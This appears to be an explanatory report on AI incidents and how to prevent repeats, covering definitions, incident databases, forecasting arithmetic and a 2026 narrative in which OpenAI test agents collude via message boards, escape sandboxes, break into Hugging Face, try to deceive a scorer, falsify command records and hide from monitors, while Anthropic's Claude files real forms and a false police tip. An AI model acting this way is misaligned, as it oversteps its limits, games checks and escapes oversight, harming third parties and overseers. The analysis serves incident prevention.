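# Preventing repeat serious AI incidents after a first one has occurred

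## What counts as a serious AI incident, and when is one a repeat?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. It is serious if the system contributes to death, grave injury, major disruption or comparably severe harm. After a first serious incident, developers and regulators know that this failure can occur, and perhaps how, but they may have little time to use that knowledge because other companies are often building systems with the same abilities. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators have worked to prevent repeat incidents for decades, but this work is new for AI and its vocabulary is not yet settled.

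An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, so it can do damage without a person choosing to act on its output. Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable models. Some developers release open-weight models by letting anyone download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

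Reward hacking is earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model scored on passing tests may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Two companies that train their models in similar ways can end up with models that reward hack in the same way, even if the companies have never shared code.

### Harm and near harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal texts before defining its terms. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, including their mental health; disruption of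 critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or other legal rights, such as those of workers and authors; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is an event that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

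Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious". Some laws set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, a statute on frontier developers, uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would meet neither threshold. OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility and the potential to recur as further dimensions of harm to record besides size.

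Sources disagree about whether an event that could have caused harm but didn't counts as an incident. The OECD classifies it separately as an AI hazard, meaning something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases, counts a "near harm event" as an incident in its *Editorial and Research Guide*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but concedes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Thirty-six experts from 12 countries had the same difficulty when they met in London that December. The Future Society's record of their discussion, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), describes a "moving boundary": narrow definitions miss early warnings, while broad ones produce too much noise.

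Whether near misses count as incidents affects which incident is the first. If they count, a harmful event that follows a near miss is already the second incident; otherwise it is a first incident that came with a warning. It is clearer to use separate terms, with "near miss" meaning an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

Near misses are still worth studying because they can expose a cause before it leads to harm. Hoefer argued in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into stages. It begins with a flaw in the system, which they call a hazard, using the term more narrowly than the OECD does. When the flaw is exposed to the outside world, it becomes a "situation", which may end in a near miss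 or real harm. An agent with needless permission to delete files is a hazard in a laboratory. Once a hospital installs it, a recent backup may make the difference between a near miss and a harmful incident.

Some harm is continuous, with no single moment at which it occurs. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. One of their examples is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. (The figure does not measure how many of those people the chatbot harmed.) The OECD wording can cover such cases, since a "series of events" can qualify and small incidents can add up to a serious one. But it makes little sense to ask whether a continuous harm has happened again. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, much as financial firms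 track fraud losses against a baseline and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance.

### Source, target and tool

Two incidents that do the same harm may need quite different investigations, depending on the part the AI system played. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance chiefly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its central term is "control incident", which means an event in which an agent breaches the limits its operator set on it, without the operator or an attacker directing it to take that action. The guidance uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI".

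In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the breach, whereas in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both, but many control incidents would involve no break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of agents that operate physical machinery without authority, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions.

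Hoefer discusses a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model in testing was assigned to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. The episode looks like a full control incident under the agencies' definition, but it is hard to find any of the OECD's four harms in it, so measured by harm it was a near miss at most. A headline count of "AI incidents" can easily mix these two scales. The agencies also define a near miss, as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and that definition does not depend on harm either.

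A control incident is also far milder than "loss of control", a term that often appears alongside it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The visa case did not come close to meeting this definition.

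Another category is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million financial scam, and The Future Society points to state-sponsored groups that began using AI tools for autonomous cyber espionage in late 2025. One of the disputes in London was whether the definition of an incident should include misuse, since the system may have worked exactly as intended. Perset and Aranda include it. That seems the better choice for preventing repeat harm, because a fraud victim is harmed whether or not the software worked properly.

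Prompt injection is a borderline case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's action as instructed and the attacker as its primary cause, though from outside it can look just like a control incident. Engineers who mislabel the incident may search the model's training for the source of spontaneous misbehavior when the flaw is in which text the agent accepts as instructions.

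Some harm fits none of these descriptions. A diagnostic system that misses a tumour has breached no limit, and nobody attacked or misused it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) therefore lists malfunction separately from attacks on AI systems, misuse and unintended actions.

### Three senses of repetition

A repeat incident is a later incident that shares a system, a cause or a type of harm with an earlier one. These three kinds of repeat can be very different. Suppose, for example, that in March a hospital's record-keeping agent deletes patient files.

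- The same system fails again: in June the hospital's agent, back in service, deletes more files.
- The same cause produces a failure at another developer: a rival company's agent wipes a law firm's archive, because both companies had trained their agents on tasks that rewarded freeing up disk space.
- The same harm arrives by a new route: extortionists use an open-weight model to write software that destroys the hospital's files.

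Repairing the agent would have prevented the June deletion. Its developer can remove the permission to delete, retrain the model or withdraw it, with little help from anyone else. A repeat by the same system is the most familiar kind, and it is close to what the AI Incident Database calls a "variant", a distinct incident that involves the same system and has substantially similar causes and harms. But the developer can only repair systems it controls. If the hospital had been running a copy of an open-weight model, the developer could have published a corrected version but could not have made the hospital install it.

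No repair at the first company would have protected the law firm. The rival needed to know why the March deletion happened, early enough and in enough detail to look for the same fault in its own training. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, support a common format for incident reports partly because it helps policymakers and organisations learn from harm elsewhere in the world and prevent similar incidents. A report that reads only "An agent deleted hospital files" is nearly useless to another developer. Its engineers would know where to look if the report included "our training tasks rewarded freeing up disk space". Wei and Heim note that existing public databases often lack the information needed for this kind of learning.

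Somebody also has to see both events and notice the connection. Gomez and colleagues include this step in their proposed procedure for deciding which incidents deserve international attention. An assessor checks whether a new incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if it does, judges them together as a cluster. The root cause may be technical, or it may relate to the model's capability or the context. They borrowed the idea from EU rules that already require financial firms to add up computer failures with the same root cause. Under such a rule, the hospital and law firm incidents would count as one problem, even if each loss alone fell below the threshold for action.

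Neither remedy would stop the extortionists. They used a different model for their own purpose, and the lesson about disk space doesn't apply to them. The hospital would benefit from a copy of its records that no program on its network can alter, and from staff who can work on paper for a week. Reducing vulnerability in this way also works against routes that nobody has thought of yet. Gruetzemacher makes a similar case on a much larger scale, and treats resilience as a separate task from responding to an incident in progress. The proposals include physical controls for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure, and supplies of food, medicine and power that would survive an emergency shutdown. The drawbacks are that people who did not build the AI, such as the hospital, largely pay for the protection, and that the faulty agent and the flawed training tasks remain unfixed.

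An incident can be a repeat in more than one sense, and a statement that is reassuring in one sense may be misleading in another. A developer may truthfully announce that its agent has deleted nothing since the fix, while the same training fault affects three competitors' products. Shared harm is the loosest connection, and the number of repeats it produces depends on how broadly the harm is defined. Many incidents repeat an earlier one if the category is as broad as the OECD's "harm to property", but hardly any do if it is as narrow as the deletion of patient files by a record-keeping agent. Anyone who calls an incident a repeat should therefore say what the two events have in common, and how closely they match.

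Counts based on press reports can also record the same incident twice. An OECD monitor uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards, and it adds articles to an event for four days. Later stories are likely to be recorded as a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Coverage of a trial or an official inquiry months afterwards could therefore be counted as a second incident, even if no new incident had occurred.

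## How did early warnings become a series of incidents in 2026?

News coverage can also put incidents in the wrong order. The incident that drew the most attention in 2026 was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had carried out the break-in. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many more cases of agents acting outside their limits. Most of those with known dates had happened before 21 July, though readers could easily have taken them for new incidents.

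The fullest account of the Hugging Face case is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety group Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, on terms the company set, and focused on the week of the break-in.

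### Warnings in May and June

The sequence began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using material from several Google Drive links but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, agents from other runs found such notes and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server.

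OpenAI reconstructed most of this afterwards, but around 26 May one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. Agents had also begun to use other people's Hugging Face accounts, whose login credentials were exposed online, though OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. The team could have pressed to pause the training runs or disconnect the server from the internet. Either step would have delayed some research. A less disruptive option was to make sure that the people responsible for security understood what the team had seen. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the company's response in July did not know that the message board existed.

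The next warning was more obvious. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server while they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

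The responders knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating and had moved beyond the test's targets, though some of the scanning may have looked normal in a hacking test. The downside of stopping would have been an interrupted evaluation. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another case, in which OpenAI did stop. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring.

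### The repair and the break-in

The agents carried on for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic crashed the package server, and an alert on 5 July brought in the incident responders. They found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server and created a permanent user account on it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

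The rebuild repaired the server quickly and competently, and erased the message board only as a side effect. By then OpenAI knew that its agents could seize control of an internal system, and it could have kept the tests suspended until someone had worked out why agents in separate runs were cooperating. The responders of 27 June had already noted the message board, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not know about it.

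By 8 July, the day after testing resumed, the agents had a new message board and had found another way onto the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model while the first message board was in use. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for less of the activity.

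Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Many agents were stuck on tasks that were impossible because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow a solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

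Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed with their first answers, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

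On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws to widen their access. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 of them were taking part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and in less than 13 hours went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of internal data. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, the agent had falsified some part of the record of its own commands, always on a small scale.

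Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected it and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, attributing the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

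On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. It could also have asked whether the attacker was one of its own agents. Its staff had seen agents get onto the internet in May and take over a server in early July, and the company was running a hacking test at the time. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone connected these facts before 20 July.

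Meanwhile, the agents were still active, now inside OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached stored passwords and keys. In a separate run that day, a different internal model found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take over the package server again, which OpenAI had by then rebuilt once. An alert about unusual credential use finally led the company to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.

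While going through the agents' files on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. In its own investigation and response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and come across the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI went public the next day, before it understood the whole incident.

Eight weeks had passed since the sighting in late May, and three and a half weeks since the alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the technical report as a record of missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The harm was small for such a large intrusion, and the incident would be hard to call serious by the OECD's standard. However, it was the most severe control incident that OpenAI had disclosed.

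### Disclosures from July to October

Anthropic reported incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside organisations testing its models had also found agents acting beyond the boundaries of their tests. Agents had now got out of test environments run by several organisations. Both announcements came so soon after 21 July that the events they described were probably over, or nearly over, by that date.

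In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. The agents used its pages to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits, as Nolan described in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, put the events in order. The first posts appeared on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned some of them up on 2 June. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and when the moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

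The Nightingale researchers believe OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June, because the activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki. If so, some OpenAI staff had dealt with agents using an outside message board five days before the on-call team let ExploitGym continue. OpenAI has not said when it found out. Reuters quoted unnamed employees who had known for weeks and felt pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company pointed out that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. A few days later, researchers identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

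OpenAI published its own standard on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The company says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but the earliest case dates from October 2025, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). One report covers the use of the package server as a message board. In two others, models or groups of agents put users' files on public file-hosting sites, once despite an instruction to use only local files. In a fourth, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, and when it still could not get the company earnings data it needed, it made the figures up. The last two reports are more about concealment. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. An unreleased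 model kept summaries for its own later use, and OpenAI found 27 in which it had written instructions to ignore its developer's messages.

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude, the company's model, had

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
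- submitted a sensitive form on a real website,
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and
- used link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than those it had reported on 30 July and 9 September.

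Philadelphia police described a case that fits the second kind. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police website that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account of a real killing there. Its instructions prohibited submitting anything destructive, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The email notifying the police of the tip went to a spam folder.

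The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. But for most of that time the company did not know about the tip, which it found in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The delay was more a failure of detection than of disclosure, and a duty to report incidents promptly would not have shortened it much.

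### Which of these were repeats?

The table shows when the main events happened and when the public learned of them. The visa forms in the table are ones that an Anthropic model filed on the State Department's real website after a practice copy failed to load.

| Event | Happened | Became public | Relation to the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access in OpenAI's training runs | May | August | Earliest event in the Hugging Face sequence |
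| Agents on the German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | September | Probably the same cause |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June to 5 July | August | Same system |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 16 and 21 July | Same system |
| Breach of OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July | August | Same system, partly with a different model |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | October | Different developer; shared cause uncertain |
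| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | October | August filings repeat those of May |

The break-in at Hugging Face was a repeat even by a strict definition. OpenAI was again running the same test on the same package server, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in had also helped to take over that server in June. OpenAI had full control over the test, the server and the model, but the break-in still came within days of a repair.

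The wiki case probably shares a cause with the message boards, since in both the agents swapped ways of cheating in whatever shared space they could write to. It is less clear whether Anthropic's cases have the same cause as OpenAI's. Nothing suggests that Claude sent the false tip to raise a score. It was carrying out a vague task on live websites. The visa forms, Claude's use of link shorteners and its ways around access tokens look more like OpenAI's spreadsheet case of 8 May, in which an agent whose task was blocked tried a workaround that nobody had approved. These cases resemble each other in behaviour, but the companies would have to compare their training to establish a common cause.

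None of these disclosures describes the third sense of repetition, in which the same harm happens by a new route. An example would be criminals using a different model to break into a site like Hugging Face. OpenAI expects such a break-in to become possible because it thinks other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

Among the events with known dates, only the filing of visa forms in August clearly came after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The rest had already happened, so no lesson from that disclosure could have prevented them. Fried and Sabin are right that the Hugging Face breach was not a one-off, but the disclosures that followed it are mostly evidence of what had been happening before. They provide little evidence of whether developers learned from the breach. The incidents also did not necessarily stop in August. A false police tip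 went unnoticed in a company's logs for 72 days, so events from the autumn may still be undiscovered.

Counting from 21 July favors OpenAI, which had seen its own first warning eight weeks earlier, in late May. The takeover of the package server, the break-in at Hugging Face and the breach of the research cluster all came after that warning.

### Was this an ordinary security failure?

Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, Fried and Sabin report. The Hugging Face case strongly supports this view. OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same login for the package server. It ran a hacking test, with the models' usual safeguards switched off, on a network with a path to the internet, and let the test continue after receiving an alert. After 20 July it cut off all outbound network access from these workloads, at least at first, which suggests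 it could have done so earlier. On this view, the agents behaved much as any intruder would in a poorly secured network, and the remedy is the basic controls that security teams already know.

The main reply is that the agents also cheated on tasks that did not involve hacking. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, argued in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) that this points to a deeper problem, and compared it to a pupil who cheats in every class instead of only in computer class. The order of events supports this, since the earliest attempt to get out came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, and the first note on the message board was a request for a protein database file. Further evidence is that the agents took only about two days to find a way past the early July repair, using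 flaws that even the software's maker had not known about. Training that rewarded cheating is part of the explanation.

OpenAI partly accepts both explanations. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the models had advanced faster than the company expected, but that the company also had things to change internally. The security explanation is the stronger one for the break-in. If OpenAI had suspended its hacking tests on 27 June until it understood the message board, the agents would very probably never have reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have done that without a theory of their motives. But suspending those tests would not have stopped the agents that had spent June editing a German wiki, because they needed only an internet connection and a page that anyone could edit.

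## How likely is a second AI incident after a first?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of an emergency repair, but one company's experience isn't enough to estimate how often a second incident follows a first. A researcher would need a list of first incidents, a record of what followed each one, and an estimate of how heavily people used the systems in between. Public databases include some of the first incidents but very little of the other information. No study appears to have calculated a repeat rate for AI incidents from these databases, so any forecast has to rely partly on arithmetic.

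### What the databases collect

The original reason for collecting reports of AI incidents was to prevent repeats. McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept making the same mistakes because their industry, unlike aviation, had no shared record of its failures. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether each report belongs to an existing incident or needs a new entry. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest matching incidents. The database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, when Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) copied it for *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a study of company filings.

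The OECD's monitor is much larger and mostly automatic. A news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. For each new entry, the software finds the ten most similar existing summaries, and a language model decides whether to merge any of them, according to the OECD. By early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Many of these caused no harm, because the total includes hazards.

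All 1,600 incidents in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Initiative's tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, come from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker is not an independent count. It adds a language model's classification of each incident by cause, type of harm and severity. Severity matters to anyone worried about a second *serious* incident, but it is hard to judge consistently. In a pilot described in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

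*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful pooled count. It combines the two main databases with a third public repository, excludes events in which no harm occurred, and merges duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

None of these totals shows how many incidents repeated an earlier one, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as nascent. The closest available measurement concerns software flaws. *X.js* (2026) examines security advisories (public notices of flaws) for packages that run on Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. Almost half of the advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. The repeat advisory typically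 came days after the earlier one for AI agents and tools, but years after for established software libraries.

The increase does not mean that half of all repairs failed, because two flaws of the same type may be in unrelated parts of a package. Developers and security researchers have also started using AI to search code for flaws on a large scale, so some of the increase may come from finding old flaws faster. AI-written code may also be adding new flaws. The advisories alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

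### Why a count is not a rate

A rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as miles driven or hours of agent activity. Incident databases don't record exposure, so their counts are not rates. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rising count can mean that each use has become more dangerous, that people are using the systems more, or that journalists are reporting more of what goes wrong.

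They tested how much this matters with self-driving cars in California, where companies testing the cars must report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the official reports reached 22 collisions a month. The two series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the database gave little indication of which months had more collisions. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant link.

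Total harm can also grow while a product becomes safer, if use grows fast enough. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations with US users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, which is a large assumption. After allowing for errors of this kind, the paper gives a probability of about 59% that the risk per conversation was falling while use grew, and about 10% that the risk per conversation was rising.

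The same study shows how much duplicates can distort a trend. A search of the OECD monitor for chatbot self-harm cases in the US found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. Many were repeated coverage of the same case or general articles about the problem. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The number of recorded repeats also depends on editors' choices. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of AI-generated election videos there prompted a search back through the local press, and warns against reading such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs. In September the database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant, arrested in 2022, who had used a network of licence-plate cameras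 to follow his estranged wife. A Californian officer's similar misuse of the same company's cameras has a separate entry. Yet a single entry covers Waymo's driverless taxis entering closed motorway construction zones in Arizona and California. Each decision is defensible, but someone counting repeats would get two incidents from the cameras and one from the taxis.

Press attention biases incident counts in both directions. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, while both the use of AI and interest in it grew enormously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says this attention inflates the count, but that individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It treats underreporting as probably much the larger bias. The OECD tries to correct for attention by also showing incidents as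 a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But a wave of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

### What companies tell investors

Companies' legal filings rarely identify specific AI incidents, so they are probably little help in finding second ones, even though companies know about failures that never reach the press. US-listed companies must tell investors about significant risks and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and read what each company filed in the 12 months after each incident. They could identify the incident itself in only four cases, or 1.3%. In three more, the filings mentioned a lawsuit or another legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the companies gave only general warnings about the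 type of technology or harm, and for the other 22 the filings contained nothing relevant.

Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar result in a larger sample, in which companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. These low figures do not show that companies broke the law. Securities rules require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's bad advice to one person is rarely important to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. The incidents that companies did report tended to be expensive. Two had reported costs of about $304 million, at the property company Zillow, and $478 million, at General Motors' self-driving unit Cruise.

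The sample also leaves out private companies and anything the press missed. Filings therefore cannot fill the gaps in the incident databases, and a company's silence after a first incident is almost no evidence of whether it has had a second.

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the sample. For a company of that size, another incident of some kind is close to certain, mainly because so many people use its products and so many journalists write about them. However, Chincholikar and Chawla rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity and only 42 as severe. The chance of a second severe incident with the same cause is much harder to estimate, because there may be only one earlier case.

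### What a single event implies

A single event allows a rough forecast. Suppose incidents of a certain kind arrive independently, at a constant but unknown rate of *r* per year, and the first came after *T* years. The likelihood of that wait is proportional to *r*e^(−*rT*). It is highest at a rate of one event per *T* years, but much higher and lower rates remain possible.

To turn this into a forecast, one has to decide how plausible each rate was before the event. Statisticians call this weighting a prior. One common choice is a prior proportional to 1/*r*, which treats a rate between once a century and once a decade as just as plausible as a rate between once a decade and once a year. The calculation then has three steps:

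1. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior cancels the *r* and leaves e^(−*rT*). Scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, this becomes *T*e^(−*rT*).
2. At any given rate, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is e^(−*rt*).
3. Averaging that chance over all possible rates gives *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the chance of at least one more event is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

If the first incident happened after three years, the chance of another within a year is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. The chance of another within three years is 50%.

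Other priors give higher figures. A prior proportional to 1/√*r*, which statisticians often use for counts of rare events, gives 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^1.5, or 35% for the same example. A flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible, so it puts much more weight on high rates than the other two. It raises the exponent to 2 and the result to 44%.

The spread from 25% to 44% comes entirely from the choice of prior, since the evidence is the same in all three cases. The prior matters this much because there has been only one event. After ten events in 30 years, which is the same average rate, the three priors give 28%, 29% and 30%. A forecast made after only one incident should therefore state its prior or give the whole range.

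The spread also greatly understates the uncertainty in the rate itself. With the 1/*r* prior and one event in three years, the central 95% of the probability covers rates from about once in 120 years to slightly more than once a year.

The choice of when *T* begins can matter even more than the prior. For the break-in at Hugging Face, *T* might begin when OpenAI first ran agents, when it first tested them on hacking, or when it built the model mainly responsible. With the 1/*r* prior, the chance of another event within a year is 50% if *T* is one year and 9% if it is ten. A wider definition of the incident shortens *T*, because a qualifying event will have happened sooner. A precise-looking forecast is therefore of little use unless it specifies the type of event and the starting date.

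### When use keeps growing

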